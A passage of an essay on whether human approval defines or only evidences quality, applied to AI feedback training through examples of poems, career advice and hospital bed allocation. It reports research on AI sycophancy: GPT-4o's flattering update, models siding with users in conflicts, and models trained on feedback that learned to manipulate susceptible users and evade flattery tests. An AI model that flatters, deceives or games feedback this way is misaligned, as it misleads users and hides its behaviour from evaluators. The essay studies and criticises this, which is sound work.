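| I was wrong, because I hadn't noticed how forced the rhymes were. | The evidence view, or the defining view if favourable conditions include careful rereading |
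| I was wrong. I noticed everything, but the poem never deserved a 9. | The merit view, or the evidence view |
| I wasn't wrong then and I'm not wrong now. I've changed. | The defining view, with quality relative to a reader at a time |
| It's as good as it ever was, but I've read too many like it. | Any view that separates a poem's quality from how much she likes it today |

Hume allows for both error and change in taste. He describes a florid, superficial beauty that pleases at first but "soon palls upon the taste", and he treats the first reaction as a mistake that rereading corrects. But a man who moves from Ovid to Horace as he gets older enjoys different poetry because his temperament has changed, not because he has discovered that Ovid was bad.

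The closest evidence on what people say about their own past ratings comes from Chakrabarty and Dhillon's interviews with 21 of their expert writers, who had just learned that AI had written some of the passages they preferred. One came close to saying she had been wrong. She said she had been looking mainly for "readability" and worried that she had chosen what was easier over what was more distinctive. Another stood by her praise and changed her opinion of AI instead, calling it "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny". Others now placed more of writing's value in the process and the intention behind it.

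However, these writers had learned who wrote the passages, which is different from growing tired of a style. It is also unclear whether that knowledge improved their judgement. If a passage's origin is part of what makes it good, they had learned something relevant. If only the words matter, marking a passage down because AI wrote it is the kind of prejudice Hume wanted judges to set aside.

People's comments on their old ratings aren't conclusive either. Someone may call a change in taste an improvement because they like to think they have improved. It might be more revealing to ask the reader whether another person who reads the poem carefully today and loves it is making a mistake. If she says he is, she thinks there is something about the poem to get right. If she says he feels as she did in January and there is nothing wrong with that, she is treating quality as relative to the reader.

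The answer also affects what a developer should do with her ratings. If she was wrong in January, the 4 should replace the 9. If her taste has changed, both ratings are correct, and the developer should record when she gave each one. If she has read too many such poems, the 9 may still be the better guide for a new reader. Averaging the ratings to 6.5 would be a mistake in all three cases.

People probably explain different changes of mind in different ways. A reader who discovers forced rhymes or a stolen line will say, correctly, that she was wrong. But if she understood both goldfish poems in January and now prefers the looser one, it is hard to see what mistake she made. The defining view fits this case well if it makes quality relative to the reader. It fits less well when one poem is much worse than the other, because most people think a reader who prefers the worse poem has missed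 something.

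## Which view fits advice

A reader who changes her mind about a goldfish poem may not have been wrong either time. Someone who likes bad advice has usually made a mistake, and she may act on the advice. The earlier example was a user who asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job that has become dull. Such questions are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% of a sample of a million conversations with Claude models were requests for personal guidance, and that 26% of those concerned work and careers.

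The user, Maria, has £24,000 in savings, spends £2,000 a month and wants to design gardens for a living. The chatbot tells her to go ahead. It says that her savings will last 18 months, that she will probably find enough clients within a year, that she has always cared more about freedom than money, and that she is braver than most people. Maria gives the response a thumbs-up.

### Facts, aims and manner

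The reply contains facts, forecasts, and claims about what Maria wants, and its tone is warm. Approval might define success for some of these elements but not others.

Maria's savings will last 12 months, not 18, even if she gives a thumbs-up when the chatbot tells her 18. For facts like this, approval can only be evidence of an answer's quality, and here it is poor evidence. Forecasts are harder to check. If the chatbot gives Maria a 70% chance of finding enough clients and she doesn't find them, the forecast may still have been sound. But if it gave 1,000 people in her position the same forecast and only 400 succeeded, the forecast was far too optimistic, however many of them liked it.

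Maria can also be wrong about her aims. Perhaps she wants freedom mainly to see more of her children, and running a business would take up her evenings. Then she has approved of a plan that defeats her purpose, and ordinary facts can show this. It is less clear what could show that she is wrong about how much income she would give up for interesting work. She may like to think of herself as someone who doesn't care about money, and approve of the reply because it fits that image. But the evidence for that would have to come from Maria herself, such as her past choices or what she says after a week's thought.

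Maria may never have decided what security is worth to her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that people can't always measure their values on a common scale, and that learning a reward from human choices suits only narrow tasks where they are willing to do so. If Maria hasn't decided, the chatbot has no existing answer to get right, and she may settle the question only by thinking the advice through. This is the best argument that her approval makes part of the advice right, but it depends on her having thought the advice through, and a click within a minute is weak evidence that she did.

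The manner of advice is the part closest to a matter of taste. If a blunt reply and a gentle one would leave Maria with the same beliefs about her savings and her prospects, and she prefers the gentle one, her preference is hard to call mistaken. But this applies only if the two replies really would leave her with the same beliefs. "Money may be a little tight" is kinder than "you will run out of money next spring", but it also gives her less information.

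### What would make leaving good for Maria?

Advice about Maria's life should presumably help her do what is good for her, and philosophers disagree about what makes something good for a person. The simplest theory is that getting what she wants is good for her. Sobel explains that on theories of this kind, a person's desires make things good for her and don't merely indicate what is good. This resembles the defining view, with wanting in place of approving. But it supports judging advice by her approval less than it seems to, because the theory concerns what Maria wants from her life, and a reply she hated might help her get that better than one she liked.

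Getting what we want can also turn out badly. In one of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. People can fail to want things they would love, such as pineapple if they have never tasted it. Maria may want her own business because she pictures herself drawing gardens and hasn't thought about chasing unpaid invoices. She may never have considered asking for a four-day week in her present job.

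Many philosophers have said that what is good for someone is what she would want if she were well informed. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two options is the one that a person fully acquainted with both would prefer for its own sake, moral considerations aside.

Railton's version works like advice from an ideal adviser. Maria's adviser would be a version of herself who has complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances and makes no errors in reasoning. What is good for the actual Maria is what this informed Maria would want her to want. The informed Maria already knows whether she would enjoy designing gardens, so she has no use for a trial month, but she would want the actual Maria, who doesn't know, to take one.

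The philosopher Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that there may be no such adviser. What a life is like depends partly on the person living it. To know what running a business would be like, Maria would have to experience it with the confidence or anxiety it would give her, but to know what staying would be like, she would have to experience it without those feelings. One person probably could not take up all these points of view and compare them fairly. Someone who could might be so unlike Maria that Maria would have little reason to trust her preferences.

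Sobel mentions the common complaint that nobody could know much about what such a well-informed person would want, so developers can't train on her approval. But Rosati's objection does little to undermine modest improvements in what a person knows. Maria can benefit from learning that her savings would run out in a year without knowing what every possible life is like. With the right figure, she is at least judging the choice she faces, which is the reason Sobel gave Enoch for preferring informed desires.

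According to a third kind of theory, some things, usually friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that counting grass is good for him. Someone who believes in objective goods will say that the man is missing a great deal, even if he knows all the facts and wouldn't want to live differently. Maria might likewise have good reason to leave a job that wastes her talents even if she were content in it. The main objection is that something can hardly be good *for her* if she wouldn't care about it however well she understood it.

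These theories differ on whether Maria could know everything relevant and still be wrong about what is good for her. Under all of them, though, her enjoyment of a reply doesn't make the plan it recommends good for her.

### When people approve of flattery

AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites Sharma and others (2023), who showed that language models tended to confirm users' beliefs and found some evidence that this was partly because training passed on people's preference for agreement.

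In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it considers often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the user ratings.

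The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It was treating the feedback as evidence that can mislead. Someone who thinks that users' approval is all there is to quality would have to say that the decision was right on the evidence available.

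OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is easier to reconcile with the view that approval defines quality. It blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Someone who holds that view can welcome the change, since satisfaction after months of use is still approval, given in better conditions. OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several personalities, so that the model's manner would depend on their taste.

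The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about conflicts with other people. They first tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

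The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users' actions and another to disapprove of them. The table compares people who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

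| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies about 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to consult the same adviser again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

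Whether the flattered participants had made a mistake depends on whether they owed an apology. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum's readers thought an apology was owed, but their verdict is a kind of approval too. Someone who defines good advice by approval could therefore say that the flattering replies were bad because most people would disapprove of them. She could then no longer define good advice by the approval of the person advised. In the live chats, nobody had heard the other side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

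Even so, many participants misjudged the flattering chatbot. They described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the researchers had told it which side to take before anyone described a conflict. Neither its support nor the other chatbot's criticism was evidence of how well a participant had behaved. Participants who thought the chatbot was impartial made the same kind of mistake as a rater who approves of a broken program because she thinks it works, so the stronger version of the defining view can exclude their ratings.

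In the experiments, a warm, human tone made no significant difference to how far participants thought they were in the right or to their willingness to make amends. Both depended on whether the reply took their side. This is some reason to let users choose a chatbot's tone but not its verdict. Participants also gave lower ratings to replies they believed came from an AI, but those replies influenced them just as much, so a low rating doesn't show that advice had no effect.

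The study measured what people intended to do, not what they did, and it compared endorsement only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as support. Each participant rated only one adviser, so the experiments don't show which reply people would choose if they saw both.

A chatbot trained on user feedback might learn to flatter only some users. Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The models learned to encourage harmful plans when a user would reward them for it, and to leave out the drawbacks. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, a model could learn to recognise them from hints in the conversation and give everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery often failed to detect the change. Because the users were simulated, these experiments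 don't show how often this happens in practice.

### What developers ask for instead

Developers now publish guidelines that ask models to seek more than users' immediate approval. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its models, tells the model to consider a user's final goals as well as her immediate desires, respect her right to make decisions about her own life, and give weight to her long-term flourishing. It accepts reliance on the model that users "would endorse on reflection". It calls flattery corrosive, but it also calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful.

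These instructions draw on several theories of welfare. What a user would endorse on reflection is close to what she would want if informed. "Flourishing" also suggests goods that may not depend on what she wants. The combination works well when the theories agree, as they do about Maria's savings. It offers less guidance when a user reflects carefully and endorses something that seems bad for her. Askell and colleagues suggest relying on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it means to be a good presence in someone's life, but the model must still judge what that wisdom implies for her.

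OpenAI revised its Model Spec guidelines in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organises them around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already aimed to maximise users' autonomy, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the two versions philosophically similar.

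If advice succeeds by improving Maria's ability to choose, a developer can partly test it without asking whether she liked it. After reading the reply, she should be able to say how long her savings would last and name an option she hadn't considered. The cheerful reply fails the first test, because she would wrongly say 18 months.

Anthropic has also measured flattery in real conversations. An AI classifier judged, among other things, whether the model would disagree with the user and whether its praise was proportionate to the merit of the user's ideas. These criteria are close to the merit view. One example of flattery was telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". The classifier found flattery in 9% of conversations about personal guidance and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against the model's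 advice.

To reduce flattery, Anthropic invented scenarios in which users put the model under pressure, and had another copy of the model grade its replies against the constitution. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, flattered users about relationships half as often as its predecessor, although other changes in training may have contributed. This method replaces the user's approval with that of an AI judge applying a written standard. A system can game the judge's approval too, but the judge has no personal reason to reward flattery aimed at the user.

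*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that an AI assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant instead of matching one person's preferences, partly because those preferences change and conflict. People already judge human advisers this way. A financial adviser who tells clients only what they want to hear is bad at the job, even if they all recommend her. Somebody still has to write the standard, and under the paper's proposal everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree to it. A company that drafts its own guidelines has done only part of that.

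### Who is the judge of Maria's life?

A natural reply is that Maria is the final judge of her own life, since she knows it better than any developer does and will have to live with the result. If she approves of the advice, a company that calls it bad seems to be replacing her values with its own.

This is right about who should decide. Maria has the right to resign even if resigning is a mistake. But her decision can be final without being infallible, like the rulings of Hart's cricket scorer, and her right to make it doesn't make a false statement about her savings true. Giving a reply a thumbs-up is also different from deciding whether to resign, since she could like the reply and keep her job, or resent it and leave.

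The reply is strongest when it concerns Maria's aims. Suppose she knows the correct figures, has thought about them for weeks and still prefers a risky year to another dull one. If what is good for her depends on her informed desires, advice that gives little weight to security is right because of what she wants. If there are objective goods, she could be mistaken, but a chatbot that has exchanged a few messages with her knows too little about her to say so. On either theory, a developer should let her considered view settle how much security matters in the advice she gets. The view that approval defines quality is therefore nearly right about this part of advice, provided that the approval is Maria's own and she gives it after learning the facts.

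Little of the approval that developers train on meets that condition. A paid annotator who rates advice to Maria doesn't have Maria's authority over her own life, so the annotator's rating carries no special weight. When Maria rates the advice herself, her rating may also affect what the chatbot tells other people. She could live for a year without an income, but if her approval makes the chatbot more encouraging to everyone, it may encourage a man with two months' savings to resign, and she has no authority over his life. Training a separate model for each user would avoid this, but each model could then learn exactly which compliments its user likes.

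Maria's authority is also weaker when the advice affects somebody else. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were deciding whether to apologise, and the person they may have wronged could not rate the reply. If Maria's partner would have to pay the mortgage alone, her approval can't settle whether the advice was fair to him.

Flattery can also undermine the authority this reply is meant to protect. If the chatbot tells Maria that her savings will last 18 months because that is what she hopes to hear, she still makes the decision, but she is choosing between options that don't exist. A developer who respects her right to decide has to check the figures without relying on her approval, and can then ask her whether the advice reflected her priorities. The two checks can't be entirely separate, because which figures to mention depends partly on what she cares about.

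## Which view fits ethical trade-offs

Maria can decide how much security matters in her own life, but raters don't have that authority over strangers' lives. When raters approve of an AI system's rule for allocating scarce hospital beds, most of the patients the rule affects have had no say in it.

Suppose the hospital has 10 beds and 20 patients. Ten are moderately ill, and 90% of them survive with a bed and 40% without one. The other ten are critically ill, and 40% of them survive with a bed and none without. The hospital could give beds first to the patients most likely to survive, give them first to the sickest, or hold a lottery that gives every patient the same chance. The table shows the expected number of survivors under each rule.

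| Rule | Moderately ill survivors | Critically ill survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best chances first | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Sickest first | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Lottery | 6.5 | 2 | 8.5 |

### Counting survivors and weighing them

Raters can be wrong about any of these numbers. A hasty rater might look only at the patients who get beds, compare nine survivors with four, and conclude that treating the sickest first leads to five more deaths. It leads to only one more, because four of the moderately ill patients survive without a bed. For questions like this, a rater's approval is at best evidence, and hospital records are better evidence.

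The records give no basis for correcting the weight a rater gives to the sickest patients. This weight, *w*, is how much a critically ill patient's survival counts compared with a moderately ill patient's. Treating the sickest first scores 4 + 4*w* and the rival rule scores 9, so a rater should favour treating the sickest first if her weight is above 1.25. The hasty rater leaves out the first 4 and compares 4*w* with 9, so she favours it only if her weight is above 2.25. If her weight is 1.5, she votes for the rule that is worse by her own values. Correcting her arithmetic would then change her vote without changing her values.

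No weight of this kind can explain a preference for the lottery. The lottery scores 6.5 + 2*w*, halfway between the other two rules, so it never scores higher than both. Someone who prefers it must care about how the hospital assigns beds as well as who survives, perhaps because she thinks an equal chance is fair. It is much harder to say whether she could be mistaken about fairness, or about her weight, once she has the figures right.

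### Who counts as a suitable judge?

If approval defines quality here, a good allocation rule is one that suitable judges would approve of in favourable conditions. Wright tried to state such conditions for one moral judgement, that a remark of Jones's was culpably insensitive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his judge examines Jones's motives and the consequences Jones could have foreseen. She makes no error of logic or non-moral fact, considers everything morally relevant and pays full attention. She must also be morally suitable, meaning that she has the right moral principles or sentiments.

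The definition gives bad results without that last condition. A panel member could know all the survival figures, reason flawlessly and still think that people born in her own town should get beds first. To exclude her as morally unsuitable, we have to assume that birthplace shouldn't matter, which is already a claim about which rules are good. The definition therefore fails Wright's independence condition, since it was meant to derive such claims from the judges' approval. It also fails his substantiality condition, because a judge who is stipulated to have the right principles and apply them without mistakes will reach the right verdict whatever makes it right.

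Whether someone is fit to judge a moral matter is partly, as Wright puts it, "irreducibly, a moral question". Colour is different, because we can test someone's eyesight without first agreeing on the colour of the car she is about to look at.

Wright found a way around a similar difficulty with intentions. People generally know what they intend unless they are deceiving themselves, but requiring that they aren't would guarantee that they are right. He proposes presuming that they aren't until there is evidence that they are. A developer could likewise presume that raters are morally suitable. But evidence of self-deception can come from a person's own conduct, as when she says she intends to take a trip and never books it. The evidence against the panel member is that she approves of a bad rule, and a developer can't use that without already knowing that the rule is bad.

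Wright concludes that moral values are neither secondary qualities, like colour, nor primary qualities, like shape. An object's shape, size, position and motion all bear on one another, and evolution may help explain why our eyes judge shape so well. He rejects the comparison with shape because he sees no similar network of connections around moral values and no plausible account of how people would detect them. His argument undermines the claim that approval defines a good allocation rule, but it doesn't show that approval is evidence of one. It is less of a threat to the merit view, because that view doesn't depend on describing good judges in non-moral terms.

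### If populations weigh lives differently

Lewis's theory does not require a morally suitable judge. As Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, Lewis held that we value something when we desire to desire it, and that the desires that count are those we would have if we were ideally acquainted with the thing. A judge of the hospital rules would have to imagine each rule as fully as she could, including what it is like to be a critically ill patient whom the hospital turns away and to be the additional patient who dies if the sickest go first. If she would then want to be a person who wants the sickest treated first, that rule is a value for her.

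The drawback is that other people might imagine all this just as fully and want something else. Lewis accepts that what "we" would value may vary between populations. Suppose people in one country would still put the sickest first after imagining all this, while people in another would save the greater number. Each rule is then good for the population that favours it.

The two populations may then be like Ann and Ben with their goldfish poems, each right by its own standard. But as LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* points out, such communities still disagree in practice about what to do. If both populations use the same hospital, telling them that they are both right doesn't settle how to allocate its beds.

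In the symposium where Lewis presented his theory, Michael Smith points out that someone can analyse moral value in terms of dispositions without thinking that any moral judgement is true. For example, if a right rule had to be one that everybody would favour under suitable conditions, and there were no such rule, then no rule would be right.

Lewis's theory also allows for personal values. He objected to ethical systems that treat everyone's welfare as equally our concern, calling them "a betrayal of our particular affections". After full reflection, a father may well want the last hospital bed for his daughter, and Lewis needn't think he is making a mistake. But a hospital rule can't favour every rater's daughter, so a developer would have to ask raters to give their own relatives no special weight. That demand for impartiality brings a moral requirement back into the description of a suitable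 judge.

### Should either side compromise?

Realists think that one rule can be better than another regardless of anyone's responses. Enoch defends this view by considering how people ought to handle conflicts, an argument Manne and Sobel set out in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*. If two friends want to spend the afternoon together, and one prefers tennis and the other a film, they should take turns or toss a coin. But if they disagree about the way to grandmother's house, the one who knows the way needn't compromise. Enoch thinks moral disputes are more like the dispute about the route. If they were only clashes between people's responses, someone who refused to compromise over a serious wrong would be acting like a friend who insists on tennis.

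The argument works well against the panel member who favours her own town, since nobody thinks the hospital should reserve half its beds for locals to be fair to her. But Manne and Sobel reply that clashes of preference often don't call for compromise either. If you have two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one. The two friends should compromise because they both want most of all to spend the day together.

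Moral disputes can also call for compromise when people have to act together. In another of Manne and Sobel's cases, two people can save a child only by agreeing on a method, and each thinks a different method is slightly better morally. If they have argued and still disagree, they should toss a coin.

A committee choosing one rule for a hospital is in much the same position. If its members have heard one another's arguments and still disagree about putting the sickest first, a vote or a compromise seems reasonable, whether or not there is a fact that one side has missed. Enoch's argument therefore supports the claim that some rules are unjust much better than the claim that every close trade-off has a right answer.

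Realists also need to explain how raters could detect moral facts. Some critics argue that the evolutionary origins of our values give us reason to question whether those values are reliable, and *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what this argument means for AI. If favouring neighbours helped our ancestors survive, we would expect people to approve of it even if it were unfair. Developers can't run a test, as they can with a program, to check how much weight a critically ill patient's life should be given.

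### Neither better, nor worse, nor equal

Perhaps close trade-offs are hard for a different reason. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that in some hard choices neither option is better, but the two aren't equal either. She calls such options "on a par".

Suppose a committee member has all the facts and judges that neither the sickest-first rule nor its rival is better. If the rules were exactly equal, any improvement to one should make it the better choice. But if one became slightly cheaper to run, she might find the choice just as hard as before. The rules are exactly equal only if *w* is exactly 1.25, but if they are on a par instead, there may be no exact weight to find.

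More information won't settle such a choice, but on Chang's account people can settle it by committing to one of the options. A community that commits to putting the sickest first gains a new reason to follow that rule. It has neither discovered that the rule was better all along nor picked at random.

In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes that AI systems should bring people in when a choice is hard in this way, and that people's responses would then contribute to how human values develop. But she doesn't want AI to follow people's preferences in general. Her example is Adam, a narcissist who might go on putting himself first even after someone had corrected every error in his logic and factual beliefs. Approval can therefore help make an option right only if values haven't already ruled it out. The panel member's rule wouldn't become a good one however committed she was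 to her home town.

This is the most plausible way for approval to define part of the answer to a moral question. Ratings work very differently. An annotator who clicks on a rule for a hospital she will never use hasn't committed anyone to it, and she would need the kind of authority Coyne describes to do so. Sceptics about parity can add that one rule may be better without our knowing it, or that "better" is vague. Either would explain why a small saving doesn't make the choice easier.

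The usual reward model can't represent parity, because one of any two scores must be higher unless they are equal. If two rules have equal scores, the slightest improvement to one puts it ahead. A developer who agreed with Chang would have to leave some pairs unranked. Evenly divided votes wouldn't be enough to identify those pairs, since half the raters might have miscounted the survivors.

### When people prefer an AI's moral reasoning

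In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 286 American adults to rate the moral reasoning in ten pairs of short passages about why an action was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair. For the other, the researchers picked the best answer written by students on an introductory philosophy course. Participants, who didn't yet know that a computer was involved, rated the AI's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

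GPT-4's higher ratings probably do not show better moral judgement. In one pair, a man holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs, and both passages call this wrong. The student says that the robber hurt an innocent man and had bad intentions. GPT-4 mentions the victim's right to safety and autonomy, and says that the robbery perpetuates a cycle of addiction and harm. Since the verdicts are the same, raters could compare only the reasons and the writing. Giving more of the relevant reasons is part of reasoning well, but GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters, about 25% more than the students' 324. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style.

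In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics advice column for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the AI's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, while the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a separate study, people also rated GPT's moral explanations slightly above those of other participants.

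On the crudest version of the defining view, GPT-4o's advice was morally better than Appiah's simply because these 900 people rated it higher. Anyone who treats approval as evidence would also ask whether they could recognise good moral advice. Appiah was also writing a newspaper column, not competing for ratings. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an earlier comparison with his column, used MBA students and a panel as well as people recruited online, but it too measured how useful the advice seemed.

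A better experiment would vary the writing and the moral content separately. One author could defend each hospital rule twice with the same reasons, once in plain prose and once in polished prose. If raters scored the polished versions higher, their ratings would be measuring persuasive writing. The researchers could also add the false claim that treating the sickest first costs five lives to the polished version, and see whether raters still preferred it. Models now write much better than GPT-4o did, so raters may find it even harder to judge the reasoning apart from the prose.

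### Raters who disagree

Even raters who ignore style will disagree about how to allocate hospital beds. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. A professional ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties were at stake: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also said which response was right, and the program searched for a rule that would explain all her verdicts. Because it needed one definite answer to each case, it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it predicted what its own trainer would say.

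A reward model can learn from people who disagree, but this doesn't make its answers better justified. Schuster and Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on a written constitution all fail when people reasonably disagree about a moral question. None of these methods gives us enough reason to believe that a controversial answer is correct, or makes it politically legitimate for the system to give it.

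The argument about evidence seems right. A vote of 60 to 40 is strong evidence for the winner only if each rater is more likely than not to be right. Nobody knows whether raters are right even half the time about how to weigh a critically ill patient's survival, or whether a right answer exists. The argument about legitimacy is less clear, because Coyne proposes representative panels in an attempt to provide legitimacy.

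Models can look well aligned if researchers test them only on easy cases. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares how often people and models make a given judgement about a dilemma. The GPT models it tested were off by 25 percentage points on average, so if 60% of people approved of an action, a typical model might approve of it 35% or 85% of the time. The models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed, and less well as agreement fell. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in allocating scarce resources, where models can seem aligned in clear cases but diverge sharply from people in contested ones.

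Matching the public's division of opinion is a sensible aim if the model is supposed to represent the public. But if one rule is better, a model that always recommended it would do badly on this measure.

Votes also don't record people's reasons. Two raters might both vote to give beds to the patients with the best chances, one because this saves more lives and the other because she thinks many of the sickest patients smoked and deserve less. The reward model gets the same label from both, although they would disagree about a ward of critically ill non-smokers. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares people and models on their reasons as well as their verdicts. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, autonomy made up 22.3% of the values models mentioned but only 5.5% of the values people mentioned.

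Training on approval may also reward answers that avoid the disagreement. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may present a disagreement as neatly resolved when it isn't, or keep to safe abstractions and never say whose interests must give way. A reply that the hospital should balance need and benefit with compassion might please supporters of both rules, but the staff still wouldn't know who gets the last bed.

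### What would count as evidence for each view

Researchers could give people the correct survival figures, let them hear from patients and doctors, and ask them again about the hospital rules. The table lists results that would favour each view.

| View | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Approval defines quality | Informed people settle on stable weights, and the only thing anyone can say against a weight is that other people respond differently |
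| Approval is evidence of quality | People who start from opposed principles converge as they correct their mistakes, and a shared upbringing or shared instincts don't explain why |
| Quality is what deserves approval | People withdraw their approval when they learn that birthplace or polished prose caused it, even if they have learned nothing new about the rule |
| Raters have authority to decide | People who lose a fair vote accept the rule as binding while still thinking it is wrong |
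| Some options are on a par | Fully informed people still find neither rule better, and a small improvement to one doesn't change that |

Convergence would be the hardest of these results to interpret, because people with the same instincts could come to agree without detecting anything. If the losing side accepted the vote, that would show that people treat it as binding, but not that it binds the patients who had no vote.

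A much easier first step would be to correct the false belief that treating the sickest first leads to five deaths, then count how many raters change their votes. Those who switch had been mistaken about the facts, and every view can accept this except the crudest version of the view that approval defines quality. The views disagree about the raters who don't switch.
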